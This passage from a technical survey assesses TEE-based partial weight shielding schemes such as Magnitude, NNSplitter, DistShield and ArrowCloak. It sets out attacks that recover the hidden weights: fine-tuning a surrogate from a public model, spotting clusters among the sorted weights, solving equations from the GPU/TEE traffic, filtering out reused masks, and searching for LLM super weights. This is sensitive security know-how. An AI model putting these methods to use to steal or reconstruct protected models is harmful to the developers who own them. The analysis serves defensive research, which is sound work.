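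This attack needs a public model that the victim was derived from, or at least one closely related to it. If the developer trained the victim from random weights, the public values are no better than guesses, because two separately trained networks usually put similar features in different units. The attack also can't fill in shielded weights in a layer that the public model lacks. For example, the last layer of a public ImageNet classifier is built for a thousand classes, so it has no values to use in the last layer of a network that sorts images into ten other classes.

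### How the benchmark attack works

Zhang and colleagues ran this attack against the Magnitude scheme and four other kinds of partial shielding. For Magnitude, the attacker copies the victim's exposed weights into the public model, so only the shielded 1% of weights keep their public values. The attacker then trains this surrogate on the victim's labels with Knockoff Nets, the method Sun and colleagues later used to test TensorShield, and uses it to guess which images were in the victim's training data.

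The query limit is 1% of the training set's size, which means fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10 and fewer than 198 for UTKFace, where the task is to sort faces into four racial groups. The main tests covered twelve cases, pairing each of four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and UTKFace) with each of three models (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16). An appendix added ResNet34 and VGG19, and Li and colleagues later merged all twenty cases into one set of results.

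Every victim in the benchmark started from a public model, as the attack requires. Zhang and colleagues then trained the victims for 100 passes through the data, with a high initial learning rate of 0.1, the same as Sun and colleagues used. A developer who fine-tuned more gently would probably leave the thief with better replacements.

### What shielding the largest 1% achieved

With the largest 1% of ResNet18's weights in the TEE, the attacker still came close to a full copy on three of the four datasets:

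| Dataset | No shield | Largest 1% shielded | Black-box | Share of gap regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 89.92% | 19.88% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 74.84% | 15.41% | 90% |
| STL-10 | 87.45% | 77.08% | 21.66% | 84% |
| UTKFace | 90.78% | 64.99% | 45.41% | 43% |

The last column shows the attacker's gain over the black-box baseline as a share of the largest possible gain. For CIFAR-10, the attacker gained 70.04 of a possible 76.03 points.

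Over the twelve main cases, model-stealing accuracy averaged 3.91 times the black-box baseline, compared with 4.28 times without shielding. Li and colleagues report an average of 3.85 times over all twenty cases, compared with 4.57 without shielding. By the measure in the table, the attacker recovered 78% of the gap on average, and at least 70% in seventeen of the twenty cases.

The black-box attacker had a public model and was allowed the same number of labels, but reached only 19.88% on CIFAR-10. The other 70 points came from the exposed weights. Hou and colleagues' own attacker had the exposed weights but no public model, and failed. An attacker seems to need both, but the two studies differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the contribution of the public model's values. A cleaner experiment would replace the same shielded weights with zeros, random numbers and the public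 model's values in turn, then train all three models identically.

Choosing weights by size also gave no better protection than the much simpler rule of shielding only the last layer. DarkneTZ, which puts only that layer in the TEE, averaged 3.92 times the baseline. For CIFAR-10, ResNet18's last layer has about 5,000 weights, so the Magnitude scheme hid 22 times as many weights for almost no extra protection on average. This is probably because the attacker can copy approximate values for most of the large weights but has to learn the last layer from scratch. Even so, the last layer was not hard to learn, since the attacker reached 87.55% on CIFAR-10 without access to it.

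A surrogate like this would also help an attacker who wanted to trick a model, such as one in a face-recognition lock, rather than resell it. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate gave the same answer as the ResNet18 victim for 91.14% of test images, including some that the victim got wrong. Zhang and colleagues then used the surrogate to craft adversarial examples, and the victim misclassified 99.73% of them, compared with 9.12% when the whole model was in the TEE.

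Shielding 1% of the weights did somewhat more to protect the privacy of the training data. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, membership inference succeeded 67.55% of the time, compared with 82.75% without shielding and 50% for guessing. Across the twelve cases, the scheme removed about a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

ResNet34 was an exception on two of the four datasets. The attacker reached only 14.31% on CIFAR-10, against a black-box baseline of 12.07%, and did no better than the baseline on UTKFace. On the other two datasets, he regained 90% and 74% of the gap. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related, so it is hard to see why 99% of the network's weights would be nearly worthless on the first and so valuable on the second. Training may have failed in the two poor runs, perhaps because early errors grew as they passed through a deeper network. A real thief could try again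 with other settings, so a developer shouldn't count on the attack failing.

### Was the black-box attacker too weak?

The black-box figures are surprisingly low. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, and the black-box attacker scored between 10.90% and 24.38% across the five networks, despite having a pre-trained model and almost 50 labels per class. On UTKFace, the attacker scored between 45% and 49% with every network, which could happen if the surrogates gave nearly every face the most common label. A more careful attacker would probably have done better, for example by training only the last layer at first or using a lower learning rate.

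This weakness exaggerates the multiples, but correcting it wouldn't make the Magnitude scheme secure. If a better black-box attack reached 60% on CIFAR-10, the attacker's 89.92% would be 1.5 times the baseline instead of 4.5 times. He would still have regained 83% of the gap, and his copy would be just as useful to him.

### How much has to move into the TEE

If 1% is too little, the obvious remedy is to shield more. Zhang and colleagues repeated the theft with larger shares of the weights in the TEE and recorded the smallest share of the network's computation that brought the attacker down to the black-box baseline. These are the results for the Magnitude scheme, as Li and colleagues later compiled them:

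| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 90.58% | 100% | 71.82% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 94.71% | 100% | 61.48% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 87.43% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet34 | 20.35% | 94.96% | 100% | 5.22% |
| VGG19 | 100% | 67.68% | 100% | 67.98% |

The average was 90.60% for the first three networks, which make up the original benchmark, and individual cases ranged from 61.48% to 100%. The average for all five networks was 82.18%.

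At these levels, partial shielding saves very little time. If computation in the TEE takes 30 times as long as on the GPU, doing 90.60% of the work in the TEE takes about 27 times as long as running the whole network on the GPU. Running the whole network in the TEE takes 30 times as long, but it gives full protection and needs no lists of positions or masks for partial results.

The entries marked 100% may be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues list no setting between 90% and 100% of the weights, so 100% means only that 90% wasn't enough. The weak black-box attacker also sets a low baseline, which is harder to match. If a better black-box attack raised it, shielding a smaller share of the network would be enough.

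Even in the lowest entry, the TEE performs a larger share of the computation than its share of the weights. For ResNet34 on UTKFace, shielding the recommended 1% of weights already met the baseline, so 5.22% is presumably the TEE's share of the computation at that setting. The TEE also has to run the non-linear layers, and large weights may be more common in early layers, where the network applies each weight at more positions in the image.

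### Why no single ratio works

No shielded share below 100% is safe for every model in the table. Shielding the original benchmark's average of 90.60% in every case would leave seven of its twelve cases short of the baseline and put unnecessary work into the TEE in the other five.

Similarity between models is also a poor guide to how much to shield. ResNet18 and ResNet34 belong to the same family, yet on CIFAR-10 one needed 100% shielding and the other 20.35%. VGG16 and VGG19 differ by three layers, but on UTKFace they needed 100% and 67.98%. STL-10 was the only dataset on which all the models needed the same amount, which was 100%.

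The share of weights a developer needs to shield is hard to predict because it depends on how well public values can replace the missing weights, how well the remaining weights can compensate for them, and how much the thief could learn from labels alone. These factors all vary with the task and the network, and a list of weights sorted by size doesn't show any of them. With so few runs per case, chance probably adds to the variation too.

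The developer can still measure the share for one model. Zhang and colleagues think this takes too much computation because there are so many combinations of models and datasets, but a developer protecting one product needs to test only that product. Training a surrogate for 100 passes on 1% of the data processes as many images as one pass through the full training set. Testing seven settings therefore takes the equivalent of about seven full passes, compared with the 100 used to train the victim. The main problem with the Magnitude scheme is that such a test will usually show that nearly everything needs shielding.

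As with TensorShield's simulated theft, the measured share is safe only against a thief no more capable than the simulated one.

### NNSplitter's own fine-tuning tests

NNSplitter changes a few hundred weights instead of removing the largest ones, so the thief has a complete network but doesn't know which weights are wrong. *NNSplitter* reports a test in which the attacker fine-tunes this network as is, using 1% to 10% of the victim's training data (500 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10) and no public model.

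The tests covered VGG-11 on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five random samples of images at each sample size. More data generally helped the attacker, though the results varied between samples. The designers suggest that some images were more useful than others for repairing the network.

To put the results in context, they also tried a cruder way of spoiling the same network. VGG-11 contains normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by a learned scale and add a learned bias. The designers set every scale to 1 and every bias to 0. On CIFAR-10, where the undamaged network had 92.39% accuracy, an attacker with 10% of the training data achieved the following:

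| What the defender changed | Number changed | Accuracy before repair | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation scales and biases | 5,504 | 13.77% | 59.15% |
| Weights chosen by NNSplitter | 876 | 10.78% | 48.75% |

NNSplitter did better on both measures with fewer than a sixth as many changes. But the normalisation method is easy to beat, because anyone who looks at the spoiled network will notice that every scale is 1 and every bias is 0. The thief therefore knows exactly which 5,504 numbers to relearn, and he has almost one labelled image for each.

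### Changes in a single layer

The designers also tested their claim that changes should be spread over many layers. They kept the number of secrets the same but confined the changes to either the first or the last layer of VGG-11. The attacker again had 10% of the training data.

Changing only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two points, and fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that loss. Errors there affect the class scores directly, but no later layers amplify them. Changing only the first layer reduced accuracy as drastically as NNSplitter does, because every later layer then receives bad inputs, but fine-tuning undid this damage too.

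The first-layer result shows that the initial fall in accuracy is a poor measure of protection. Two obfuscated models can both be useless before fine-tuning, yet one may be far easier to repair. The first convolution of a standard VGG-11 has only 1,728 weights, and the rest of the network still works, so fine-tuning just has to find replacements for that small, known set. A thief with a related public model might not need to train at all, since he could copy its first layer.

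When the changes are spread out, training has to correct many layers at once. Each layer's gradient also passes through other damaged layers, which probably makes it less reliable. This is a good argument for spreading the changes, and it would also apply to a scheme that removes weights.

### Would the thief do better to start again?

An attacker with 5,000 labelled images can fine-tune the obfuscated network or train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning reaches 48.75% accuracy, compared with the original network's 92.39%, but this result is informative about the protection only if training from scratch would reach less than 48.75%.

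The designers don't make this comparison, but two experiments described earlier come close to it. Bai and colleagues, who proposed Phantom, trained networks from random weights on 10% of the training data and reached an average accuracy of 51.32%. That average includes CIFAR-100, where 10% of the data is only 50 images per class, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone was probably higher.

Zuo and colleagues' black-box attacker reached about 75% accuracy using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 40,000 altered versions of them. Much of that accuracy may come from the extra labels the attacker got from the victim model, but anyone who owns the device can get those too.

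Neither experiment used VGG-11, so the comparison isn't exact, but someone training from scratch on 5,000 images would very likely still get more than 48.75% accuracy. If so, the fine-tuning test used a weak attack. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning is a bad way to repair this network, but gives little evidence of what the thief could achieve by other means. The 59.15% for the normalisation method may have the same problem.

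The exposed weights are a worse starting point than random numbers, which is surprising because they make up more than 99.99% of a good network and still contain nearly everything the victim learned. A plausible explanation is that the few corrupted weights cause such large errors at first that training changes thousands of healthy weights to compensate, destroying much of what they had learned. If so, the attacker might do much better with a smaller learning rate, or by holding most of the network fixed for the first few passes.

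Bai and colleagues' re-test of NNSplitter supports this. Fine-tuning at the lower of their two learning rates repaired most of the damage with the same 10% of the data, so the protection that NNSplitter's designers measured seems to depend heavily on how the thief fine-tunes the model.

### How the two attackers compare

The attacker who defeated the Magnitude scheme had less data than the one who failed against NNSplitter, and far more of the network was missing:

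| | Attack on the Magnitude scheme | Attack on NNSplitter |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet18 | VGG-11 |
| Labelled CIFAR-10 images | Fewer than 500 | 5,000 |
| Source of labels | The victim's answers | The original training set |
| Public model | Yes | No |
| Weights missing or wrong | 111,700 | 876 |
| Does he know which ones? | Yes | No |
| Accuracy reached | 89.92% | 48.75% |

These results don't show that NNSplitter is the stronger defence. The attackers differed in two important ways, whether they had the public model and whether they knew which weights to replace, and no single experiment here separates the effects of the two. NNSplitter's designers assumed a thief with little data and gave him the obfuscated model. Zhang and colleagues assumed that anyone who steals a fine-tuned model will also download the public model it came from. The download is free, and this assumption seems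 much more realistic.

Li and colleagues could have answered part of this question in their 2024 benchmark, but they left out NNSplitter because preparing its models takes so much training. They still list it among the schemes that expose a large amount of private information, since nearly all of its weights remain readable. This is a fair description of the design, but they did not measure what a thief can do with the exposed weights.

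Sun and colleagues included the Magnitude scheme in their 2025 comparison and added the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, but their attack was no stronger than the one in the earlier benchmark. A stronger attack is hardly needed to make the case against the scheme, given how much accuracy the existing one recovers.

### What more labels would change

Extra labels improve both the attack on a partly shielded model and the black-box baseline, in which the attacker can't read any weights. An attacker with enough labels could train a good copy without the exposed weights, so having them would save only time and computing. The exposed weights therefore matter most when labels are scarce.

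This, along with the weaknesses of Zuo and colleagues' attacker, may help explain why hiding 40% of the rows kept that attacker close to the black-box baseline, while Zhang and colleagues usually had to hide most of the network. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had fewer than 500 labels and so relied mostly on the exposed weights, which meant that almost any left exposed gave an advantage over the black-box attacker.

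If few suitable images exist for a task, the developer therefore has reason to worry about every exposed weight. If such images are easy to find, limiting queries may protect the model more than any choice of which weights to shield, because a thief can still collect labels by querying a perfectly shielded model.

The more important test missing for NNSplitter is an attack that uses a public model. A thief would have to find the wrong weights before replacing them with public values, because the corrupted network doesn't show where they are, as it does under the Magnitude scheme.

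## Can an attacker find or compute the hidden weights directly?

To repair NNSplitter's damage with public values, an attacker first has to find the altered weights. An attacker who can identify them from the exposed weights alone hardly needs to train the network, because every other weight is already correct. The attacker may also be able to calculate hidden weights from the data that pass between the GPU and the TEE.

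### Clipping the largest weights

NNSplitter makes tiny weights large, so an attacker might undo some of the damage by capping every weight. *NNSplitter* reports a test of this attack, known as norm clipping, on obfuscated models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attacker picks a fraction t between 0 and 1 and sets two limits:

```
lower limit = t × most negative weight
upper limit = t × largest weight
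```

The attacker then clips every weight outside these limits to the nearer one. As t fell, accuracy rose at first because clipping reached more of the altered weights, then dropped because it also damaged normal weights. The best accuracy was still under 50%, which the designers take as evidence that the scheme is resilient.

However, the initial rise is evidence against the scheme. Clipping changes only the largest weights, so it could hardly have helped unless many of the altered weights were among the largest.

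Clipping is also a crude repair. Suppose a network's largest weight is 0.30, and NNSplitter has changed another weight from −0.00115 to 0.285. With t = 0.5, clipping does this:

| | True value | Exposed value | After clipping | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weight | −0.00115 | 0.285 | 0.15 | 0.15115 |
| Normal weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The altered weight keeps more than half of its error, and the normal weight gains an error of about the same size. A thief who knows the design also knows that the altered weights started near zero, so he would have no reason to leave a suspicious one at 0.15. The 50% ceiling applies to clipping, not to what he could recover by identifying the weights.

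### Do the altered weights look normal?

NNSplitter lists stealth as a requirement, meaning that nobody should be able to tell altered weights from normal ones. It gives two arguments that the scheme meets this requirement but reports no statistical test.

Their first argument is that altered weights stay within 95% of the network's original range, so a simple range check won't catch them. But a value within that range can still be very unusual. If ResNet18's 11.17 million weights followed a bell curve, only about ten would lie beyond 95% of the minimum or maximum. The optimiser may also push its changes to those limits, because its penalty depends only on how many weights change, not on how far they move. If most of the 275 altered weights ended up there, they would greatly outnumber the unaltered weights there. Real networks have more extreme weights than a bell curve predicts, which would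 weaken the contrast, but the clipping test suggests that some contrast exists.

The range also covers the whole network, so a layer whose own weights never exceed 0.05 could contain an altered weight of 0.285, which would stand out to anyone who looked at that layer separately. AdvParams, the older gradient-based scheme, avoids this by using each layer's own range.

The second argument is that NNSplitter's changes, unlike those of AdvParams, are hard to retrace through gradients, but an attacker can use gradients without retracing the defender's steps. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) outlines an attack that uses gradients from a small dataset to locate anomalous weights, then fine-tunes selectively. Against existing defences, the attack produced copies 3.37 times as accurate as a black-box copy. It has separate methods for schemes that shuffle or rescale weights, so this figure doesn't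 measure how well it finds a few altered weights.

### Clusters in the sorted weights

An attacker can also look for altered weights without any data by sorting the exposed weights. *MirageNet* describes the sorted weights of a trained network as a smooth curve, which partial obfuscation interrupts with clusters. An invented example shows the top of such a list:

```
normal:       0.11  0.12  0.14  0.17  0.21  0.30
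obfuscated:   0.11  0.12  0.14  0.17  0.21  0.285  0.285  0.285  0.30
```

Three nearly identical values are suspicious in a part of the list where weights are normally far apart. An attacker who isolates such a group can retrain only those weights.

*MirageNet* credits this observation to *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract describes a more general weakness in TEE-based obfuscation, the "fragility of randomness", and reports that it lets an attacker recover about 97% of the secret model. The abstract doesn't mention sorting or attach the figure to a particular scheme.

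*MirageNet* adds little independent evidence about NNSplitter. It rates the scheme's security as low without testing it, and it describes the altered values as random, although an optimiser chooses them. The preprint is also unfinished: its abstract still contains a note to replace one of the percentages with the real value. *MirageNet* did test the Magnitude scheme and found that stolen copies were 2.44 times as accurate as a black-box copy, compared with 2.60 times for an unprotected model. This agrees with the larger benchmark described earlier.

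The most direct challenge to existing schemes is an attack in *DistShield* (Song, Xiong and Sun, 2026, *IEEE Internet of Things Journal*). The paper found that these schemes leave anomalous clusters in the distribution of weights, which reveal which weights are protected. The attack uses these clusters to recover over 97% of the model's performance without queries or training. For a ResNet18 with 93.07% accuracy, 97% would be about 90.3%. In NNSplitter's own tests on CIFAR-10, neither clipping nor fine-tuning recovered much more than half of the original accuracy.

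Song and colleagues' abstract doesn't name the schemes or models they attacked. It describes methods that obfuscate critical weights and keep the key in the TEE, which closely fits NNSplitter. But the 97% figure can't be treated as a result against NNSplitter specifically, since it may come from a scheme that is easier to detect.

### How precisely does a thief have to find them?

A thief who has a related public model can tolerate wrongly flagging many correct weights as altered. If the altered weights are somewhere among the largest 1% in the exposed copy, he could replace that whole 1% with public values. Most of the replaced weights were correct, but a fine-tuned weight is usually close to its public value, so replacing it does little harm.

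This would put the thief in almost the same position as the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' test of the Magnitude scheme. That attacker lacked the largest 1% of ResNet18's weights and still reached 89.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 500 labels. Nobody appears to have tried this against NNSplitter, and it would fail if many of the changes were small or if no public model were related to the victim model. Where it works, the thief only has to narrow 11.17 million candidates down to 111,700, which is much easier than finding 275 exact positions.

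### Making the altered weights blend in

Song and colleagues' answer to the clustering problem is to alter the weights in a way that preserves their distribution. They don't describe the method in the abstract. One simple way to get this effect would be to swap existing weights:

```
public model      [ 0.31,  -0.19,  0.00,  0.24 ]
victim model      [ 0.30,  -0.20,  0.001, 0.25 ]
exposed copy      [ 0.001, -0.20,  0.30,  0.25 ]
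```

The exposed copy contains the same four numbers as the victim, with the first and third swapped. Sorting either set produces the same list, so neither sorting nor clipping can reveal the swap.

DistShield is also designed to alter as few weights as possible, and it chooses them by iterative pruning. In this method, the developer usually removes the weights that matter least, measures the effect on accuracy, and repeats until only a small critical set remains. Song and colleagues report that protecting 0.013% of the weights is enough. In ResNet18, that would be about 1,450 weights, roughly five times as many as NNSplitter alters. Storing a value and a position for each would take about 10 KB, which fits easily even in a small TEE.

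DistShield reports a tenfold reduction in the accuracy of model stealing and 11% more computing time in the TEE. Both figures are hard to interpret without their baselines. A fall from 90% to 9%, for example, would raise the same doubt as Phantom's results, because a thief could do better by training his own network. The reduction would also be weaker evidence of security if the only attack tested was the one that looks for clusters, since DistShield is designed to remove them. The 11% applies to computation inside the TEE, whereas a user would notice the total delay, including the time spent moving data.

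A more serious problem is that a normal-looking distribution doesn't hide changes from someone who has the public model. In the example above, subtracting the public values from the exposed copy gives

```
[ -0.309, -0.01, 0.30, 0.01 ]
```

The two swapped weights are obvious because fine-tuning moved every weight by at most 0.01, while the swap moved these two by about thirty times as much. The contrast could be larger in real models, since fine-tuning can change weights by less than a hundredth of their size. To pass this check, each altered weight would have to stay close to its public value, and then the change might not do much damage. Matching the overall distribution does not resolve this conflict for the defender. It disappears only if the victim has no close public relative, for example because the developer trained it from random weights.

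### A warning from schemes that alter every weight

A defender who transforms every weight doesn't have to hide a few altered ones. But this can remove one statistical trace and leave another, as happened with a scheme called ArrowCloak.

*Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, studies defences that rescale and shuffle groups of weights. Each group is a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Rescaling changes the vectors' lengths and shuffling changes their order, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, so an attacker can match each exposed vector to the vector in the public model that points in almost the same direction. The paper's own defence, ArrowCloak, changes the directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each vector.

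In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this defence by examining all the arrows together. Every arrow moves along the same secret line, so the line shows up as a pattern across the set. The attacker can estimate the line, remove it, and match what is left to the public model. The attack needed no queries or training data. It recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden matches in all six combinations of model and task. In the classification tests, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the victim models on 94.39–99.54% of inputs.

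ArrowCloak's designers argued mathematically that recovering the weights amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers needed to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Without that proof, ArrowCloak may be an easy special case of the problem.

Using more secret vectors made the attack less effective. A rebuilt language classifier agreed with the victim 95.53% of the time with 64 vectors and 48.05% with 512, which is no better than chance on a task with two answers. Even with 512, the attacker recovered 99.98% of the hidden order, and the TEE had to store and compute much more.

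ArrowCloak passed the test its designers planned for but failed one they hadn't considered. DistShield has passed a cluster-based test, so it would be sensible to check it against the public model next, layer by layer.

### What the traffic gives away

Even perfectly disguised weights can leak while the device is running. Suppose an attacker on NNSplitter sees a layer's input x, the GPU's output and the TEE's corrected output. The difference between the two outputs is

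```
corrected − uncorrected = sum of (c − w′) · x over the altered weights
```

The attacker can read every exposed weight w′ and estimate the constant c, so he lacks only the positions. No published attack appears to use this equation against NNSplitter, but the equation follows directly from the scheme's correction formula.

The four-weight filter used earlier to explain the correction shows how much one observation can reveal. Its uncorrected output was 1.005 and its corrected output was 0.1464, a difference of −0.8586. If only one weight had changed, each candidate would produce a different value:

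| Weight | Exposed value | Input | Difference if this weight were altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.3012 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 2 | 0.3976 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 3 | **−0.8586** |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.2512 |

Only the third weight fits. If the filter has more altered weights, the attacker needs more observations to tell them apart, but each new input provides another equation.

Under the Magnitude scheme, such equations reveal the missing values instead of the positions, as the worked example for that scheme showed.

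A convolution can provide many of these equations from one image, because it applies the same filter at many places. In an early layer of ResNet18, a filter has 576 weights and produces 1,024 outputs for a small CIFAR-10 image. One image could therefore provide more equations than unknowns, even if the attacker treated every weight in the filter as unknown. Neighbouring parts of an image are similar, so some equations add little, and the attacker might need several images. In the last layers, a filter has 4,608 weights and produces only 16 outputs. The attacker would then need at least 288 images, or far fewer if he used the fact that very few weights have changed.

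The attacker doesn't need labels for any of this, because he learns from the numbers inside the network. In a fine-tuning attack, a lack of labelled images would limit him. The images don't have to belong to the victim's task either, as long as they produce varied inputs to the layer.

### Why masking needs the non-linear steps

The TEE can block these equations with the one-time pad described for the Magnitude scheme, which masks everything it releases with fresh random numbers. The TEE can subtract the mask's effect after a multiplication by weights, because that operation is linear. ReLU doesn't have this property. Suppose the true value is −2 and the mask is 5:

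```
ReLU applied to the true value:           ReLU(−2)     = 0
ReLU applied to the masked value:         ReLU(−2 + 5) = 3
after subtracting the mask:               3 − 5        = −2     (wrong)
```

The TEE therefore has to remove the mask before every ReLU, which is why schemes of this kind keep the non-linear steps inside.

The type of number also affects how well a mask hides a value. If a value lies between 0 and 1 and the mask between 0 and 10, a masked value of 10.9 reveals that the original was at least 0.9. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* explains the usual solution, which is to convert all values to whole numbers and let sums wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock. If the prime were 11, a value of 7 and a mask of 9 would add up to 16, which wraps around to 5. Since every mask is equally likely, a 5 could have come from any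 original value.

NNSplitter takes its TEE design from ShadowNet, which masks its inputs in this way, so a faithful implementation should be protected. TensorShield's unmasked layers lack this protection.

### What fresh masks cost

Masks weaken one of the main arguments for hiding only a few weights, which is that the secure hardware has little to compute. NNSplitter's corrections for ResNet18 take at most 281,600 multiplications per image. Running fresh masks through the same layers takes about 550 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. The GPU can't do this work, because whoever controls it would then see the masks.

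The Magnitude scheme precomputes the mask effects, so the device has to store them. For one small image, ResNet18's 17 main convolutions produce 557,056 values. At 4 bytes each, they take 2.2 MB, about 2,700 times as much as the secrets NNSplitter keeps for the same network. A 10 MB TEE could hold enough for four predictions. The device could encrypt more of them and keep them in ordinary storage, where a gigabyte would last for about 450 predictions.

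For larger models, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* measured the slowdown when the TEE computes fresh masks during inference, using a language model with 8 billion weights on a server processor with SGX. One matrix in each layer takes up 224 MB as 32-bit whole numbers. The first word of output took 187 seconds with fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE built its masks from a small precomputed set. Across the tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. The software used only one processor thread, so a better implementation would probably narrow the gap, but not enough to make a phone responsive.

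Frequent exchanges add further delays. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues blame these exchanges for much of the overhead in schemes with security guarantees, and describe the faster schemes as insecure.

### Why reusing masks fails

Preparing a few masks in advance and mixing them in new proportions for each input saves time and memory. For the 8-billion-weight model, ten prepared masks cut the memory for each layer from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB and the computing time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds.

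But every mixture of the ten masks lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the data passing through the layer have thousands of dimensions. After seeing slightly more than ten mixtures, an attacker can work out that space and filter it out, which exposes most of the hidden data. Choosing a random subset of the masks each time doesn't help, because the mixtures are still in the same space. More masks would need more memory, and a 128 MB TEE has room for at most 56 per layer in this model.

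*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports an attack that recovered the secret order of one layer's weights in about six minutes. The attack ran against a simulation of a scheme that shuffles all the weights, so the result doesn't directly measure the risk to a scheme that hides only a few. But if an attacker can filter out the masks, he can read the inputs and outputs again and go back to solving equations for the hidden weights.

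Using a single mask repeatedly is even worse, since subtracting one masked input from another removes the mask completely:

```
(x₁ + p) − (x₂ + p) = x₁ − x₂
```

*MirageNet* may have this problem. Its pseudocode prepares the correction for one global mask before deployment, but has the TEE generate new noise for each input. The correction cancels only that one mask, so either the device reuses the mask or the outputs are wrong.

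Mao and colleagues' Amulet avoids the layer-by-layer exchanges. The TEE transforms all the weights before inference begins. For each input, it transforms the data once, lets the GPU run the whole obfuscated network, and restores the final result. The GPU never receives a corrected output from the middle of the network, so the equations above don't arise. Amulet causes the roughly three- to fivefold slowdown mentioned earlier. The developer doesn't need an importance score, because no weight stays in its original form.

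## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers with a few million weights. Language models have billions, so partial shielding would save more memory and time. Xiong and colleagues, who designed LoRO, put the usual limit on secure memory in edge devices at 128 MB. At 2 bytes per weight, that holds 64 million weights, less than 1% of a 7-billion-weight model. They also report that running a language model entirely in the TEE takes 112 times as long as running it unprotected. TZ-LLM avoided most of that slowdown, but it needs system changes that an app developer can't make.

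The Magnitude scheme wouldn't fit either. One per cent of 7 billion weights is 70 million, and storing a 2-byte value and a 4-byte position for each would take 420 MB. A developer would need a much smaller set of important weights, and research on compressing language models suggests that one exists.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can stop a language model from producing sensible text. They call it a super weight. These are their results for Llama-7B:

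| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model | 69.22% | 6.08 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words.

Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward step, which expands the vector for each word and then projects it back to its original size. The super weight is in the matrix that projects it back, usually in an early layer. One input to this matrix is unusually large, and the super weight amplifies it:

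```
inputs         = [ 0.5,  200,   1   ]
weights        = [ 0.3,  1.5,  -0.2 ]
output         = 0.15 + 300 - 0.2 = 299.95
```

Connections that skip layers carry this huge value through the rest of the model. Without it, the model gives too much probability to common words such as "the". When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the huge value, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

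Anyone with the model can find a super weight by running a single prompt and looking for a layer with a spike in both the input and the output of this matrix. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

Later work confirmed the effect, though it may not be universal. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed known super weights from five models, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix and saw no effect. One of these models had larger top weights than one whose perplexity rose, so magnitude alone is a poor predictor of a weight's importance. But they didn't look for activation spikes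 in these five models, so they may have missed super weights there.

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many subnetworks. All the models had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when he removed the weights that caused them. Wesel suggests that training that spreads work across the subnetworks also keeps any one weight from becoming essential. The evidence is a small test in a company blog post, but it suggests that some developers would have no super weight to shield.

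### Fragility and the cost of recovery

A developer might conclude that one or two shielded weights could protect a whole language model. This confuses two quantities:

```
fragility         = loss without the weights − loss with them
cost of recovery  = the data, queries and computation a thief needs
                    to bring the loss back down
```

Yu and colleagues measured fragility. Protection depends on the cost of recovery, which is very low for a single weight.

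If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the thief can usually copy the missing value from that model. Yu and colleagues checked two instruction-tuned models and found their super weights at the same positions as in the original models. Fine-tuning may not change the values at all. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, which raised its accuracy on a science quiz from 60.65% to 66.88%. The super weights are in other matrices, so their values did not change, and anyone could download them from the public model even if the developer shielded them.

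If the developer trained the model from scratch, the thief can search for the shielded weight's value. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values. The thief could try a hundred of them, measure perplexity on a page of ordinary text each time, and search more finely around the best one. This takes no labels and no queries to the victim. He doesn't need the exact value, since amplifying Llama-7B's super weight changed its score on each of the seven tests by at most 1.1 points.

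Hiding the super weight's position as well as its value, as NNSplitter does, would help only a little. The large input arises before the super weight acts on it, so an attacker could still use that input to find the right column. In Llama-7B, that leaves 4,096 candidate positions. Trying a hundred values at each takes about 410,000 short trials, and gradients would probably narrow the search.

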